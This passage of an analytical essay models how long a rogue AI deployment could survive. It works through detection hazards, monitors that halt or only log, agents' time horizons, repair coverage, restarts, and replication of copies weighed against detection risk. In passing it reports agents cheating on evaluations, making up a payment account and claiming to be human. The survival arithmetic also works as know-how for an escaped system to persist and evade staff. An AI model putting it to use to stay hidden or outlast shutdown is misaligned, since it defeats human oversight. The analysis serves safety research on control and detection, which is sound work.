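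Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Suspicion Adds Up*, model the detection of malicious employees through decoy resources, which honest staff have little reason to touch. An employee's status moves from benign to suspicious to malicious as contacts accumulate, with a constant rate at each stage. If contacts came once every 30 days on average, a rule requiring one contact would catch 63% of malicious employees within 30 days, compared with 26% for two contacts and 8% for three. Requiring more contacts can still be sensible because it reduces false accusations. They find that the best threshold depends on how harmful those are compared with delayed detection.

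Measured detection delays can mislead because they usually leave out the cases that nobody caught. *StepShield* (2026), a test of how quickly monitors catch misbehaving agents, counts the steps from an agent's first violation to detection, but averages only the runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. A monitor that caught a tenth of cases immediately and missed the rest would score very well on this average. The test therefore also reports the share of all rogue runs caught early, which counts misses against the monitor.

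A deployment faces a much higher hazard during an active investigation than under background monitoring, because an investigation concentrates people on one suspicion, while monitoring spreads a little attention over everything. METR judged in June 2026 that agents could not make a rogue deployment robust to a high-priority effort to shut it down, though it expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Suppose monitoring has a 0.5% chance a day of starting an investigation, and an investigation has a 20% chance a day of ending the deployment. The deployment would then last 205 days on average, 200 before the investigation starts and 5 after. Using one blended hazard for both periods would greatly understate the hazard once an investigation had started.

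Some investigations also close too early. Axios reported, for example, that OpenAI's staff looked into an alert in June and let the run continue. If half of all investigations wrongly end in dismissal, still after five days on average, and the deployment then goes unnoticed again, it goes through an average of two cycles of detection and investigation, which doubles its mean lifetime to 410 days. Avoiding those dismissals would shorten that lifetime far more than making investigations faster.

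### Monitors that stop and monitors that record

In Bouke's model, a monitor that halts an agent has its own hazard, so evading it would let the agent run longer. Evading a monitor that only records doesn't change how long the agent runs, but it leaves gaps in the data, so researchers underestimate how often agents overstep their limits. Bouke warns against merging the two cases.

A monitor that halts rogue deployments can produce the same number of alerts as one that only logs them, so the difference is easy to miss. Suppose two companies each have 100 rogue deployments. At both, errors end deployments at a hazard of 1% a day, and a monitor detects deployments at the same rate. The first company's monitor halts them and the second's only logs them. After 30 days each monitor has detected about 23 deployments, but 55 are still running at the first company, compared with 74 at the second.

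A monitor that only alerts staff doesn't stop a deployment by itself, so its effect on survival depends on how fast staff respond and how often they dismiss alerts. According to Axios, OpenAI wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would let some of its alerts stop a deployment directly. Records can also matter later, if someone reads them during an audit or investigation. The hazard then jumps that day, however long the evidence has been there.

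### Weighing the two cases

For any one deployment, the case for a rising hazard looks stronger. A deployment raises its own risk of detection as it leaves traces and grows, and defenders also learn, as the searches after the Hugging Face incident showed. The hazard would fall only if defenders' attention faded faster than the deployment became visible. In the growth example, if fading attention halved each copy's hazard every 60 days while the number of copies doubled every 14, the total hazard would still rise, and the median survival time would be 70 days instead of 59. The total hazard would stay constant only if fading attention halved each copy's hazard every 14 days.

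A small deployment that never grows is a harder case, since its hazard could easily stay flat for months or decline. Mixing such deployments with growing ones produces a pattern that neither kind has alone. Suppose half of all deployments stay at ten copies and half double every 14 days, with the same 0.02% hazard per copy:

| Day | Copies, if doubling | Still running, fixed size | Still running, doubling | Average hazard among survivors, per day |
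|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 44 | 94% | 87% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 195 | 89% | 47% | 1.5% |
| 90 | 861 | 84% | 3% | 0.8% |
| 120 | 3,804 | 79% | almost 0% | 0.2% |

The average hazard among surviving deployments rises for about two months and then falls back to its starting level, although no individual deployment's hazard falls. The average falls because deployments that stayed small make up a growing share of the survivors, reaching 96% by day 90. If staff found a rogue deployment that had been running for a year, its age would be poor evidence that a large or growing one could last as long.

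## How soon would an unsupervised agent ruin its own operation?

Nobody has measured how often unsupervised agents make mistakes that end their own operation. The closest data come from METR, which pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do timed tasks, then runs AI agents on the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the agent succeeds in 50% of attempts. Since 2025, researchers have argued over what these results imply about the hazard an agent faces as it works.

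### From a half-life to a falling hazard

The argument began with *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, in which Ord showed that METR's results on 170 tasks roughly match a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. On this model, an agent's half-life is its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task because agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

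If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about 0.5. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord thought was close enough to a third given the noise. Humans fit the model less well: about half of METR's human testers succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave about 6% succeeding at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. People may be better at correcting their mistakes, or the figures may mix testers of different ability (the frailty effect again).

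In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to the same kind of data:

S(t) = exp(−0.693 × (t/T)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task in human working time and T is the time horizon. When k is 1, this is Ord's constant hazard. When k is 0.6, the hazard ten hours into the work is 40% of what it was after one hour. Hamilton's estimates of k were between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in February, because every model's k was significantly below 1, and concluded that agents' hazard falls as a task goes on. Newer models had improved by facing a lower hazard at every point in a task, while k had hardly changed.

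METR itself uses a third curve, the log-logistic:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)ᵝ),

where β is a slope that sets how steeply success falls with length. It fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance. The choice makes little difference near the horizon and a great deal far from it. The length of task at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on the Weibull fit than on the log-logistic, and Ord says the data don't show which is right.

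### A month of work under three curves

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of 16 hours, its operation requires 720 hours of human work (30 days of one person working around the clock), and any failure ends the operation. The three curves then give very different results.

| Human hours of work | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 74% | 75% |
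| 16 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 32 | 25% | 35% | 36% |
| 160 | 0.1% | 6% | 14% |
| 720 | 3 in 100 trillion | 0.1% | 4.5% |

At 32 hours, the Weibull and log-logistic figures are so close that only a very large set of tasks could distinguish them. At 720 hours they differ by a factor of about 40, and both are billions of times higher than the constant-hazard figure. The value of k matters as much as the choice of curve. The Weibull chance of completing 720 hours would fall from 0.1% to about one in two billion if k were 0.9, the top of the range for leading models, and rise to 6% if k were 0.37, the human value.

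There is hardly any data for the last row. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR has few very long tasks, and it has had to guess how long they take a human more often than it has for shorter ones. Across that interval, the Weibull chance of completing 720 hours ranges from about two in a million to 5%.

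The horizon has since grown well past 16 hours. METR published new estimates on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that cites The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, 720 hours is 18 horizons instead of 45. At the reported pace, the horizon would reach 720 hours in early 2028.

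Even a well-measured horizon could be wrong by a constant factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift all the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applying that factor to 40 hours gives these chances of completing 720 hours:

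| Time horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 hours | under one in a trillion | 0.2% | 5% |
| 40 hours | 4 in a million | 2% | 9% |
| 92 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 16% |

Cheating also makes test results harder to apply to an unsupervised agent. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before release and reports that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored attempts to exploit the test instead of solving the task. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. An agent that passes a test by finding the expected answer in the test's files could not do that when its own operation depends on the work.

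### Why the success curve can't settle it

Hamilton and Ord inferred the hazard within a task by comparing tasks of different lengths. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ruiqi Zhao proved that this inference doesn't work. If some tasks are harder than others, any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks whose hazard rises as the agent works. A log-logistic slope or Weibull k fitted at 0.6 therefore shows only that the true k within tasks is at least 0.6. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, but the fitted k was 0.53.

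Frailty again explains this, because the long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately easy ones. An agent that has got through 100 hours of work may simply have been doing something it was good at. If the deployment then has to take on a new kind of work, that project may be as dangerous as the agent's first.

Running the same task twice can help to separate these possibilities. Suppose a task has a difficulty Z, and the cumulative hazard over a task of length t is Z(t/s)ᵏ, where s is a fixed scale. The chance that one run succeeds is exp(−Z(t/s)ᵏ). If the runs are independent, the chance that two both succeed is

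exp(−2Z(t/s)ᵏ),

which is the chance that a single run succeeds at a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, two successes are as likely as one success at twice the length. If k is 2, the hazard builds up so fast that two successes are as likely as one at 1.4 times the length.

At the time horizon, a single run succeeds half the time by definition. If the slope is 0.8, two runs will both succeed on 33% of tasks when k is 0.8, 36% when k is 1 and 43% when k is 2. The more often an agent passes both times or fails both times, the stronger the evidence for a rising hazard. Close agreement between runs means that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, which flattens the success curve. If the curve still falls as steeply as METR's does, the risk within each task must be rising with length.

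METR's figures for GPT-5 allow a rough check. On tasks near the model's horizon of about two and a quarter hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never at another third and sometimes at the rest. If it succeeded half the time on average at that last third, two runs would both succeed on at least 42% of the tasks. That is much closer to the figure for k = 2 than to the one for a constant hazard.

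### What the repeated runs found

Zhao applied the method to two public releases of METR's data. The older release has 41,629 runs of 170 tasks, and the newer has 24,008 runs of 228 tasks. The analysis covered 33 models from the first release and 20 from the second, each of which had attempted at least 60 tasks more than once. The releases share 155 tasks, so the second is only partly a fresh test.

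A fault in the computers might cause runs launched together to fail together. That would make repeated runs agree too often and create a false impression of a rising hazard. Zhao therefore made a second comparison using only runs from different batches, counting runs as one batch unless they started at least an hour apart.

In the analyses that Zhao counts as formal evidence, no model's 95% interval lay entirely in the range for a falling hazard. In the older release, the five strongest models all had intervals from separate batches that lay entirely in the range for a rising hazard. GPT-5 had an estimated k of about 3.3, with an interval from 1.9 to 8. The newer release gave weaker results. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in separate batches, and three of those five had intervals entirely in the rising range. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated k of about 1.8, but its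 interval just included a constant hazard. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard, even with all pairs of runs included.

These results depend on several assumptions that the data can't verify. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and any differences in how often METR repeated each kind of task must not distort the comparison. The success curve must also be log-logistic. Separating batches removes only the dependence within a batch, so a fault that persisted for weeks could still make runs in different batches agree. For the strongest models in the older release, a correlation between runs of about 0.57 or more could explain the result without a rising hazard. Zhao's test for such correlation within batches was too weak to rule this out.

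The hardest assumption to defend is that a two-hour task resembles the first two hours of a longer one. METR never observes the same task at two lengths. A 16-hour task might be a different kind of job that is harder from the first minute, in which case k above 1 would mean only that difficulty grows faster than human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, then rose steadily. Moving the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

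Zhao's proof removes the main reason to think that agents get safer as they work. The repeated runs suggest, but do not establish, that the hazard rises. Zhao proposes testing agents several times on increasingly long portions of the same task.

### Errors that breed errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) gave language models a simple task that the researchers could extend to any length. At each turn, the model looked up numbers in a table it had been given and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but accuracy at each turn still fell as the run went on.

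To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories containing more or fewer mistakes. Models made more new mistakes when they could see old ones. Larger models still had this problem, but models trained to reason at length before answering mostly did not. Nearly all leading agents now reason this way, so the effect may be much weaker in them. However, the test involved keeping a running total, which is far simpler than managing a business or a computer network.

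Even a small effect of this kind compounds. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of an error at each step, and each past error adds half a percentage point to that chance. It would make about 3.4 errors in its first 200 steps and 38 in its first 600, compared with two and six if errors had no after-effects. The hazard rises because the agent is working with the results of its earlier errors, so repairing them would lower it again.

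The pattern is different when agents can choose to stop. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, an experiment on delayed rewards by Bogdanov and colleagues, agents stopped before the end in 17.6% of 84,540 runs, and in 6.2% of all runs they stopped at the first decision. The hazard over the remaining steps averaged under 1% a step. Some of that drop probably reflects differences between the eight models, since a few of them accounted for a spike of stops near the start. Agents gave impulse as the reason for 43% of stops early in the run and 16% of those late in the run, while reasons such as tiredness or boredom rose to about 20%. These were older and mostly small models making a deliberate choice, so the results are weak evidence about fatal mistakes by current agents.

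### Agents in charge of a business

Simulated businesses resemble a deployment more closely, because an agent has to keep paying its costs for months. Backlund and Petersson (2025), of Andon Labs, built *Vending-Bench*, in which an agent runs a vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. The simulation ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

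Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, started each run with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, but its worst run lost money. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, lost track of their orders or got stuck in repetitive loops, and they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's working memory filled up, so running out of memory does not seem to be the main cause.

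In one run, Claude thought a delivery had failed and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. A rogue deployment that tried to contact the FBI would probably reveal its existence.

Newer models do much better. *Vending-Bench 2*, which Andon Labs released in November 2025, simulates one year, starting from the same $500. Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. Average balances don't show how many runs nearly failed, and five runs per model are too few to measure a small risk. Even if all five last the year, the true chance of ruin within a year could be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

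Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with a small, real shop in *Project Vend*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. It sold goods below cost, gave discounts to nearly anyone who asked and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The value of the business fell from about $1,000 to under $800. At that rate the money would have lasted about five months.

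Around April 1, the agent claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blazer and tie, then sent alarmed messages to Anthropic's security staff after employees corrected it. It soon returned to normal. In a second phase, reported in December 2025, newer models with better tools ran the business at several sites and mostly stopped losing money, although employees could still talk them into bad deals.

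Project Vend is the best real example of an agent making many serious errors over several weeks without ending its operation. But the agent was sheltered, because people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves, everyone knew it was there, and its owners wanted it to continue. Its losses came from running a shop whose customers were mostly playing with it. A hidden deployment would not have to deal with such customers, but it would also have nobody to fix its mistakes.

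### Most failures are not fatal

The three-curve example assumed that any failure ends the deployment, which is far too strict. When an agent fails one of METR's tasks, it has usually produced a wrong answer or run out of time. A deployment that failed this way would waste some effort but could try again or do something else. A mistake is fatal when it loses something the deployment can't replace, such as its only copy of a vital file or the last of its money.

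Let f be the share of failures that are fatal, and w the amount of work the deployment does each day, measured in human hours. If failures come at a constant rate, an agent with a horizon of T hours fails 0.693/T times per human hour of work on average. The error hazard is then

e = 0.693 × f × w / T per day,

and, if nothing else can end the deployment, its median lifetime is T/(f × w) days. For a horizon of 40 hours:

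| Human hours of work a day | 1 in 10 failures fatal | 1 in 100 fatal | 1 in 1,000 fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 days | 11 years | 110 years |
| 24 | 17 days | 167 days | 4.6 years |
| 120 | 3 days | 33 days | 333 days |

The share of failures that are fatal therefore matters as much as the time horizon, and nobody has measured it. Benchmarks don't record it because they reset everything after each task. Project Vend gives only a loose bound. If the agent made 100 serious mistakes during its month of operation and none was fatal, the fatal share could still be as high as 3%, which would give a median survival time of 11 days at 120 hours of work a day.

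The fatal share probably isn't constant either. An error that costs 5% of the budget is harmless at first, but 20 of them use up the starting money unless the deployment earns more. Such losses would make the error hazard rise even if the agent made mistakes at a steady rate. But a deployment can often choose its own work. If it sticks to routine jobs it already does well, its hazard may be much lower than the average over METR's tasks, many of which are meant to be hard.

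GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon, but METR normally runs each task only six times, which is too few to distinguish a 10% chance of failure from a 0.1% chance. An agent with a 10% chance of failure would pass all six runs 53% of the time. If a daily job carried that risk and a single failure ended the deployment, only 4% of deployments would last 30 days, compared with 97% at a 0.1% risk.

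### Human hours and calendar days

METR says its horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though it is often mistaken for the length of time an agent can run on its own. METR also says that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent working five times as fast as a person, day and night, would get through 720 human hours of work in six days. An agent that did one human hour of work each day would take almost two years. If the risk comes from the work itself, working slowly would let an agent last more days but not get more work done.

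How long a deployment survives is also different from how long its tasks are. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work between them. A week-long METR task is one connected piece of work, in which the results of one step determine the next. Keeping a deployment running would probably involve both kinds of work. Paying a monthly bill is a short task repeated, while moving the whole operation to new machines is closer to a single long one. A one-hour task gives the agent few chances to go wrong, but it faces those chances again each time it repeats the task.

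### What benchmarks leave out

Nobody works against the agent in METR's tests. As Ord notes, METR lists three ways its original tasks may differ from real work: a computer could score all of them, agents did not interact with other agents, and limits on resources were lax. A rogue deployment would have scarce computing power, and other people and programs would keep changing the systems it relied on, even if nobody knew it existed. If a software update or an expired password threatened the operation once a month, and the agents coped with it 90% of the time, only 28% of deployments would survive a year.

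METR found that agents also succeed less often on messier tasks, and that their success rate drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program checking it. The technology writer Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based time horizons with figures from inside two AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. If the 33-fold gap also held at 50% success, a 40-hour horizon would shrink to 1.2 hours. Under the log-logistic model, the chance of running for 720 hours without a failure would then be 0.6% instead of 9%.

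That gap probably overstates the handicap for a deployment that only has to keep running, because its maintenance work doesn't have to meet a colleague's standard of quality, as research at an AI company does. METR's human times also come from people who are new to each task, so they may be longer than an experienced person would need, and an agent that had maintained one system for weeks would know it better than a newcomer. The share of failures that would be fatal is unknown, and it affects the estimate more than any of these corrections. With a horizon of 1.2 hours and a daily workload that would take a human 24 hours, the median lifetime would be half a day if one failure in ten were fatal, and 50 days if one in 1,000 were.

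## How much do repair and backup copies extend survival?

An agent that makes a serious mistake may still put it right in time. Call a fault any problem that would end the deployment if nothing fixed it. If faults arise at a rate φ per day and the agent repairs a share c of them (the repair coverage), the error hazard is

e = φ(1 − c).

With one fault every ten days on average, and no other cause of ending, the results are:

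| Share repaired, c | Fatal hazard, per day | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7 days |
| 50% | 5% | 14 days |
| 90% | 1% | 69 days |
| 95% | 0.5% | 139 days |
| 99% | 0.1% | 693 days |

Raising c from 95% to 99% removes four-fifths of the faults that go unrepaired, so the median survival time grows fivefold. Halving the fault rate would only double it. Survival therefore depends heavily on small differences in c, which are hard to measure when c is high. An agent that repairs 95% of its faults still has an 8% chance of repairing 50 in a row, and at this fault rate 50 faults take about 500 days to arise.

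### Why some faults go unrepaired

An agent has to notice a fault before it can repair it, so c is the share of faults it notices multiplied by the share of those it can fix. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) measured noticing and fixing separately. The researchers had AI agents write programs that run without calling a model at each step, for jobs such as playing an arcade game or adding and removing servers as demand changes. The agents also wrote checks to report trouble. The researchers then changed the environment so that the programs began to fail, and counted how many failures the checks reported.

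The checks that OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote caught all eight failures in a survival game, but missed 52% of failures in an arcade game, 64% in the server job and 89% in a job compiling daily reports. When the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired about nine-tenths or more of the failures its checks had missed. In the server job, even perfect repair would leave c at 36%, which gives a median survival of 11 days at one fault every ten days. When the researchers replayed ten-day deployments, a perfect repairer with the same checks recovered almost none of the lost work, while a better monitor recovered most of it.

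Codex missed far fewer faults when its instructions said that only a failed check would call it back. Its miss rate fell from 69% to 6% in the arcade game and from 95% to zero in the report job, although the 95% interval for that zero extends to 37%. Three open-weight models given the same instruction still missed 84% to 100%. An unsupervised agent would presumably know that nobody else was checking for its faults, so Codex's lower miss rates may be the better guide to how it would perform. If such an agent noticed 94% of faults and fixed 90% of those, c would be about 85% and median survival 45 days.

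An agent that works step by step sees the result of each action, which should help it notice mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by such agents. The agents recovered from 55% of their errors in desktop tasks and 33% in web tasks, usually within two or three steps. A few recoveries took dozens of steps, and the records end when the task ends, so some of the errors counted as unrecovered are censored. In the desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 46%. Current models are probably better than either.

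Agents completed 60% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18% when they recovered from only some and 21% when they recovered from none, which suggests that partial repair helps little. The figures don't estimate c, because most of these errors, such as typing into the wrong box, would not threaten a deployment.

Agents can also lose the knowledge they need for repairs. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with ten kinds of memory system over 50 to 200 working sessions. Over 50 sessions, agents that repeatedly condensed their memories into a summary lost 22% to 88% of the tested facts, depending on the model. Systems that stored everything lost no facts, but their agents increasingly answered with a similar entry instead of the right one. The answers still looked normal, so this kind of damage is easy to miss.

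Memory loss of this kind would make c fall as a deployment went on, but it isn't inevitable. When Claude Haiku 5.5 managed its own notes, it lost about 1% of the facts and gave an outdated value for only 4% of those that had changed.

Repairs can cause new faults as well. If a repair does this with probability b, the chance x that a fault eventually proves fatal, either directly or through a later fault, satisfies x = (1 − c) + cbx, so

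x = (1 − c)/(1 − cb).

When c is 99%, setting b to 10% shortens median survival from 693 days to 624, and setting b to 50% only halves it. Repairs do more harm if each one leaves the system a little harder to fix. If every repair adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the next fault is fatal, the median drops to about 290 days.

### Ageing and scheduled restarts

Ordinary software also gets worse as it runs. It fails to release memory it no longer needs, and small errors build up until it slows down or crashes. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed stopping a program and restarting it at once from a clean state. They tried this on a system that collected billing data at AT&T. For long calculations, they proposed restarting from a saved checkpoint, which makes the program more likely to finish.

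Programs written by AI seem to age too. *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) reports that memory use rose significantly over time in most of its tests, though some human-written programs aged as much.

Suppose an agent's error hazard starts at zero and rises with age by 0.02 percentage points a day, as the detection hazard did with accumulating traces. The median lifetime is again 83 days. Restarting the agent every ten days would raise the median to about 700 days if each restart returned the hazard to zero. If 1% of restarts are fatal, a cycle of τ days adds about 0.0001τ² + 0.01 to the cumulative hazard. The average hazard per day is then lowest when τ is ten, which gives a median of about 350 days. The median would fall to 69 days with daily restarts and to about 140 days with restarts every 50 days.

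A schedule like this helps only if the hazard rises over time. Dohi, Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation*, proved that when the failure rate is constant or falling, the cheapest policy is either to restart as soon as the software enters a state in which it could fail or never to restart. They also doubt that a repair usually leaves software as good as new, so one of their models adds a restart after every repair.

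It is still uncertain whether AI agents' error hazard rises over time, and restarting has limits as a remedy. An agent restarted from a checkpoint saved after the fault arose still has the fault, and one restarted with an empty memory loses what it had learned.

### Copies that replace one another

A deployment can outlive any single copy of the agent if running copies start new ones. The standard model is the birth–death process, which biologists use for populations. Each copy fails at rate μ and starts another at rate λ, independently of the others.

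Let x be the probability that the line descending from one copy eventually dies out. The first thing to happen to that copy is failure, with probability μ/(λ + μ), or replication, with probability λ/(λ + μ). After replication there are two lines, and both must die out. So

x = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)]x².

The solutions are 1 and μ/λ, and the smaller one is the probability that a single copy's line eventually dies out. When replacement is faster than failure (λ > μ), that probability is μ/λ, so the probability that all n copies' lines die out is (μ/λ)ⁿ. *Birth and death processes in phylogenetics and population genetics* (Tavaré, 2025) gives this result and the probability of extinction by any given date.

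If each copy fails at a rate of 0.05 a day and starts replacements at a rate of 0.06 a day, a line that starts from one copy eventually dies out 83% of the time. The chance that every line dies out falls to 16% with ten starting copies and 1% with 25. Most of the danger comes early, since a line that starts from one copy has a 56% chance of ending within 30 days. Lines that last a year contain an average of about 226 copies by then. In this model, long survival comes from growth, but the detection hazard would probably rise with the number of copies.

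When copies fail faster than they replace themselves, extinction is certain and extra copies add little time. *Estimating the distribution of time to extinction of infectious diseases* shows that the average time to extinction then grows only with the logarithm of the starting number. With the failure and replacement rates swapped, the median time to extinction is 15 days for one copy, 120 for ten, 322 for 100 and 549 for 1,000.

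No deployment could grow forever, because computing power and money run out. *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (2015) proves that if individuals compete, so that crowding raises the death rate, extinction is certain even when births outpace deaths at first, though it may take a very long time. With room for only ten copies and the original rates of 0.05 and 0.06, the deployment lasts 332 days on average. Faster replacement can extend survival more than a larger reserve. If there is room for only three copies, but a running copy needs just two days on average to start a replacement, the deployment lasts 870 days on average.

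With room for five copies and the same two-day replacement time, the model gives an average survival of 139 years. That figure isn't credible, because the model assumes that copies fail independently.

### Failures that all copies share

A common-cause failure is one event that ends all the copies at once. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that such events can defeat the purpose of having backups, and credit the nuclear industry with leading work on them since a 1975 safety study. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for groups of components that share a mission, manufacturer, environment or maintenance routine. Copies of one AI model would share most of these. They have the same weights and may well rely on the same computing provider and source of money.

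If common-cause failures arrive at a rate g, then however many copies there are,

S(t) ≤ exp(−gt).

The rate at which all copies fail together, g, is often set with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also take out all the others. If each copy fails at 5% a day, a beta factor of 2% gives a g of 0.1% a day, which would cut the 139 years to a median of at most 693 days. A beta factor of 10% lowers that limit to 139 days.

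Nobody has measured the beta factor for AI agents, and the NRC warns that uncertainties in this kind of analysis can lead to overestimates. But the factor may well be high. If the deployment's survival depended on a task like the METR ones that GPT-5 failed on every attempt, ten copies would probably do no better than one.

### What each extra copy costs

More copies also give staff more to find. Suppose that each copy fails at 2% a day, that nothing replaces it, and that each copy adds 0.5% a day to a detection hazard that ends the whole deployment. If detection stays at its initial level, the chances over 60 days are:

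| Copies at the start | At least one copy has not failed | No detection | Deployment survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 74% | 22% |
| 2 | 51% | 55% | 28% |
| 3 | 66% | 41% | 27% |
| 4 | 76% | 30% | 23% |

A second copy helps, a third makes almost no difference and a fourth nearly cancels the gain. With ten copies, survival falls to 5%.

Holding detection at its initial level means assuming that a failed copy remains as easy to find as a running one. If failed copies no longer added to the risk of detection, three or four copies would give the best survival, at 36%. A failed copy probably adds less risk than a running one but still adds some, because a stopped agent may leave records behind.

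The best number of copies also depends on the length of the period. A second copy can at most double the chance that at least one copy is still running, but the detection risk it adds accumulates over time. After 139 days, that added risk alone halves the chance of survival, so from then on a single copy always does better than two.

The trade-off between redundancy and detection remains even when failed copies are replaced quickly. If the deployment could replace a failed copy in two days on average, its median lifetime would be about 60 days with two copies and 46 with three, compared with 28 for a single copy with no replacement. Faster replacement could raise the two-copy median to at most 69 days, the limit set by the two copies' 1% daily detection hazard.

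This assumes that finding one copy leads staff to the rest. If staff removed only the copy they found, adding copies would always extend survival, so the effect of extra copies depends heavily on how thoroughly staff follow up a first discovery.

### Does a fresh copy start at a disadvantage?

If an agent's hazard falls as it works, a fresh copy starts again at the higher early hazard, so a deployment that passes its work from copy to copy would do worse than one that keeps a single agent. For example, a project of 160 human hours could be done by one agent with a time horizon of 40 hours, or by ten copies of that agent doing 16 hours each. In both cases, any failure ruins the project.

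| Weibull shape, k | One agent | Ten copies in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling hazard) | 20% | 2% |
| 1 (constant) | 6% | 6% |
| 2 (rising) | 0.0015% | 33% |

The argument is sound if k within a task is below 1, but Zhao's proof removed the main evidence for that. If the early failures come from hard tasks instead, a fresh copy that takes over an easy task faces no extra risk.

A new copy can also start from saved progress. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of how developers run and maintain agents, describes tools that resume a run from an earlier saved state or split it into several runs, and agents that store corrected procedures for later use. A copy that inherits its predecessor's working state may also inherit much of the predecessor's lower hazard, along with any hidden mistakes.

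Dividing up the work also allows retries. With k at 0.6, each 16-hour piece succeeds 67% of the time. Copies that noticed every failure and could retry without limit would finish every project. If they missed half of the failures, they would finish only 11% of projects, fewer than the 20% one agent would finish alone. The benefit of many copies therefore depends on noticing faults, as the benefit of repair does.

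The argument also doesn't apply to a backup that takes over only after the working agent has failed, because without the backup nothing would be running, however risky its first hours are.

### What recovery and replication tests have found

Recovery tests show that agents can handle faults their designers planned for. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) deliberately introduced faults into agents' work. A fixed workflow that could not recover from faults failed every time. A system with a specific remedy for each type of fault succeeded every time on two types, out-of-date information and contradictory evidence, though only within the test's own templates.

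Unanticipated combinations of faults are harder to recover from. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) describes a workflow that recovered almost instantly from anticipated failures. When several unanticipated failures occurred together, it ran to the end with steps missing and reported no error. Over months of operation, an agent would presumably meet many faults of this kind, so its c would be lower than tests with planned faults suggest.

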